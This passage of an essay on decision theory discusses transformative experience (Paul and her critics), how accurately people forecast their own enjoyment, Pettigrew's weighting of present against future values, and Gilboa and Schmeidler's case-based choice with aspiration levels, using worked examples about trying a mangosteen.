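Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, reply instead that what an outcome feels like matters much less than Paul assumes. They call someone who values outcomes mainly for how they feel a "texture fetishist". For example, a person might have a child because they think raising one is worthwhile, which they can judge without knowing how it feels. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds some truth in Paul's account for new tastes that a person tries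 in a safe environment, where nothing else important is at stake. If that is right, her argument applies better to trying a mangosteen than to becoming a parent.

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) rejects the charge of fetishism. She describes a man, blind from birth, considering an operation that would let him see. He could then see sunsets and watch films with his family, but would probably find it harder to get around, because new sight can't fully replace the skills he has built over a lifetime. Moral principles don't determine which life he should choose, so he has to consider what each would be like.

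Villiger (2023) defends Paul's view that the unknown value can always outweigh the known ones, but argues that people can still choose rationally and authentically by combining testimony with their past and present desires. But his 2024 survey lists whether such choices can be rational as an open question. According to *L.A. Paul* (Ferriss 2025), Paul is writing another book on transformative experience, which will also cover humility and the "fear of mental corruption".

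### How well people predict what they will enjoy

The case for relying on other people's reports is stronger if people are bad at predicting their own enjoyment. In *Predicting a Changing Taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked people to predict how their liking for pieces of music and for foods such as ice cream and yogurt would change over about a week of daily repetition. The changes individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced. Unlike someone about to eat their first mangosteen, these participants had already tried what they were judging.

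Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, compared people's own predictions with the report of one other person. In the first of two experiments, undergraduate women each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time magazine's account, some women first saw the man's photograph and a short profile listing his age, height, home town and favourite things, while the others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy the date before meeting him.

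The women who knew only the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The analysis covers 25 women, although *Time* gives the total as 33, presumably because some supplied the ratings for the others. In the second experiment, 88 participants predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and the result was the same. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent. Yet participants in both experiments believed that information about the event itself would lead to better predictions.

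A later National Science Foundation grant report describes a successful replication in Korea. It adds that people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers' reports, but the two were equally useful.

This works less well the more tastes differ. If women's enjoyment of a date with the same man has a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting one woman's rating from another's will typically give an error of about 14 points. If the standard deviation is 30, the typical error is about 42 points, and the photograph might be a better guide. Averaging many women's ratings removes much of this error, but not the part that comes from a woman's own unusual tastes.

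Villiger also cites a 2022 analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who combined earlier studies and found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against Paul's claim that new experiences pose a special difficulty. But it doesn't show that people predict either kind accurately, since they did poorly at predicting their feelings about ice cream.

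None of this is direct evidence about outcomes far better or worse than any before. A speed date lasts five minutes, and the rating scale stops at 100, so it can't show how much better a date was than anything the woman had experienced before.

### When the experience changes the people who report it

Paul's strongest argument against relying on other people's reports is that the experience may have changed what those people care about, which has little to do with authenticity. Vampires may say they love being vampires because the bite changed what they value. She also asks the reader to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy and content afterwards, which would be a poor reason to have one.

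Real reports can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Villiger quotes a finding that people with serious conditions, from paraplegia to cancer, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people do when imagining themselves with those conditions. The healthy people may be predicting badly, the patients may have come to value different things, or the patients may now give 80 out of 100 to a day they would once have given 50. A healthy person should adopt the patients' figure if the first explanation is right, but not if the last one is, because the patients' 80 would then stand for less wellbeing than the healthy person's 80.

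Pettigrew's answer is to combine the utilities a person has at different times. Suppose someone who values time with friends is considering adoption. By their present values, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 5. If they adopt, they will come to value family more, and will then think adopting is worth 8. If they don't, their values will stay the same. With a weight of β on their future values and 1 − β on their present ones, the two options are worth

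adopting: 2 × (1 − β) + 8 × β = 2 + 6β

not adopting: 5.

They should adopt if β is more than one half. Doubling the parent's numbers, so that 8 becomes 16, lowers this threshold to about 0.21. As with the shopper who may or may not like bananas, the answer depends on how the person puts two utility functions on one scale.

Pettigrew says he doesn't know what rationality requires of β. A left-wing voter might reasonably give little weight to the right-wing views they could hold in thirty years. But a person who refuses to adopt a child only because the values they would have as a parent differ from their present ones seems to be making a mistake. He considers letting people's preferences about their own values determine β, but rejects the idea because those preferences can change too.

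### Judging by resemblance

When nobody can give a trustworthy report, the person may still know about a similar outcome. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler base a general theory of choice on similarity, for problems in which people can't easily list everything that might happen. In one example, a couple hiring a nanny use references to learn how each candidate did with other families, and they give most weight to the families that resemble their own.

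In this theory, a past case consists of a problem q, the act someone chose, and the result r. A person facing a new problem p scores each act a by adding up its past results, weighted by similarity:

U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all past cases in which someone chose a.

The similarity s(p, q) is a number from 0 to 1. The sum includes only cases the person knows about, their own or other people's, so they never have to imagine results nobody has observed.

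An act with no past cases has an empty sum, which is 0. The zero of the utility scale therefore can't be arbitrary here, although it is in ordinary expected utility theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret it as the person's aspiration level, the level of utility that the person regards as just good enough. If H is the aspiration level, each past result counts as its ordinary utility minus H. Scoring an untried act at 0 treats it as if it would give exactly H.

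In their example, a person has chosen one act ten times, with a payoff of 1 each time, and another act twice, with a payoff of 4 each time. All the past problems are equally similar to the present one. If the aspiration level is 0, the first act scores 10 and the second 8. If it is 2, the first scores −10 and the second 4. An untried act scores 0 at either level, so the person would not choose it.

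This basic formula gives a mangosteen and an unknown cheese the same score, because the person has tried neither. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore also allow for similarity between acts, so that someone considering a new flat can learn from having rented another in the same neighbourhood. Suppose the person has eaten the fruits with utilities 0.7 and 0.4 once each, and judges a mangosteen's similarity to them to be 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. With an aspiration level of 0.6, the mangosteen scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.01.

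| | Aspiration level 0.6 | Aspiration level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.7 fruit | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| The 0.4 fruit | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Mangosteen, judged by resemblance | 0.01 | −0.095 |
| Cheese that resembles nothing familiar | 0 | 0 |

The person should eat the 0.7 fruit if they have the lower aspiration level and choose the cheese if they have the higher one. At the higher level, the mangosteen is a worse choice than the cheese because it resembles foods that the person now finds disappointing, while they have no evidence against the cheese.

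Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a weighted average instead of the sum. For the mangosteen, this average is (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4)/0.7, or about 0.61. Like Bordley's average of foreseen events, it can never be higher than the best similar outcome or lower than the worst. The average also gives strange results when resemblance is slight. If the only food that resembles the cheese is an unripe persimmon worth −3, the cheese is valued at −3 however faint the resemblance. If the resemblance disappears, the cheese's value jumps to the aspiration level.

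### An aspiration level that keeps the search going

A person with a fixed aspiration level may stop exploring too early. If the level is 0.6 and they find the 0.7 fruit first, that fruit's score rises by 0.1 each day and they never taste anything else. After 20 days its score is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and a mangosteen's is still 0.

In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) let the aspiration level change with experience. The level has to be realistic, meaning that it moves towards the best average result so far, and ambitious, meaning that it either starts high or rises above that average from time to time, though less and less often. They proved that someone who faces the same problem repeatedly will then choose the best option almost all the time in the long run.

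Raising the aspiration level to 0.8 is enough to make the person with the 0.7 fruit try a mangosteen, because each of the 20 past meals then counts as −0.1 and the old favourite scores −2. If the mangosteen is worth 4, it becomes the new favourite and the aspiration level starts to rise towards 4. If it is worth 0.1, the aspiration level gradually falls back towards 0.7, and once it is below about 0.73, the old favourite again scores higher than the mangosteen.

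The sum works better than the average here. When every option falls short of the aspiration level, each use of an option lowers its total, so the person eventually returns to options they dropped after one unlucky result. With the average, a person could permanently avoid a good restaurant after a single bad meal.

This is one of the few methods that can lead a person to a utility of 4 without having to guess how high utility can go. With an aspiration level of 0.8, the person takes the same first taste whether the best mangosteen is worth 1 or 1,000. A person who relies on a high starting level instead needs to know how high is enough, which depends on the unknown best outcome.

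But the theorem is about the long run, so it doesn't help someone who will choose only once. The method also doesn't account for how bad an untried option could be, so a person who raised their aspirations would taste an unknown mushroom as readily as a mangosteen.

### Learning what new options are usually like

People seem to use a more moderate form of resemblance. In *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman and Niv (2015) asked how people value an option they have never tried. In their model, options in the same environment tend to have related values, so a person uses what they have learned about the options there as a starting point for valuing a new one. Someone who has eaten five good dishes at one restaurant and five poor ones at another should expect a new dish to be better at the first restaurant. In two experiments, they found evidence that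 people learn such patterns and use them to predict the value of novel options.

This makes searching more efficient than giving every new option the same starting value. It also explains why the Deliveroo customers could pick out promising restaurants they had never used. But the starting value mostly reflects ordinary past results. A person whose dishes have all been worth between 0.3 and 0.7 will expect the next one to fall in that range. The probability they give to a dish worth 4 depends on the shape they assume for the distribution.

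When nobody has had an experience, the only evidence left is its resemblance to other experiences. The first patient to have a new kind of operation can't ask earlier patients. Suppose the operation resembles two older ones, one worth 3 and the other −5. A patient who gives these weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will value the new operation at 1.4 and have it, while a patient who weights them equally will value it at −1 and refuse. Gilboa and Schmeidler regard similarity as subjective, and show how an observer could work out a person's similarity judgements from their choices. But the patient has to make those judgements before choosing, and a weighted average of the two values can't be above 3 or below −5.
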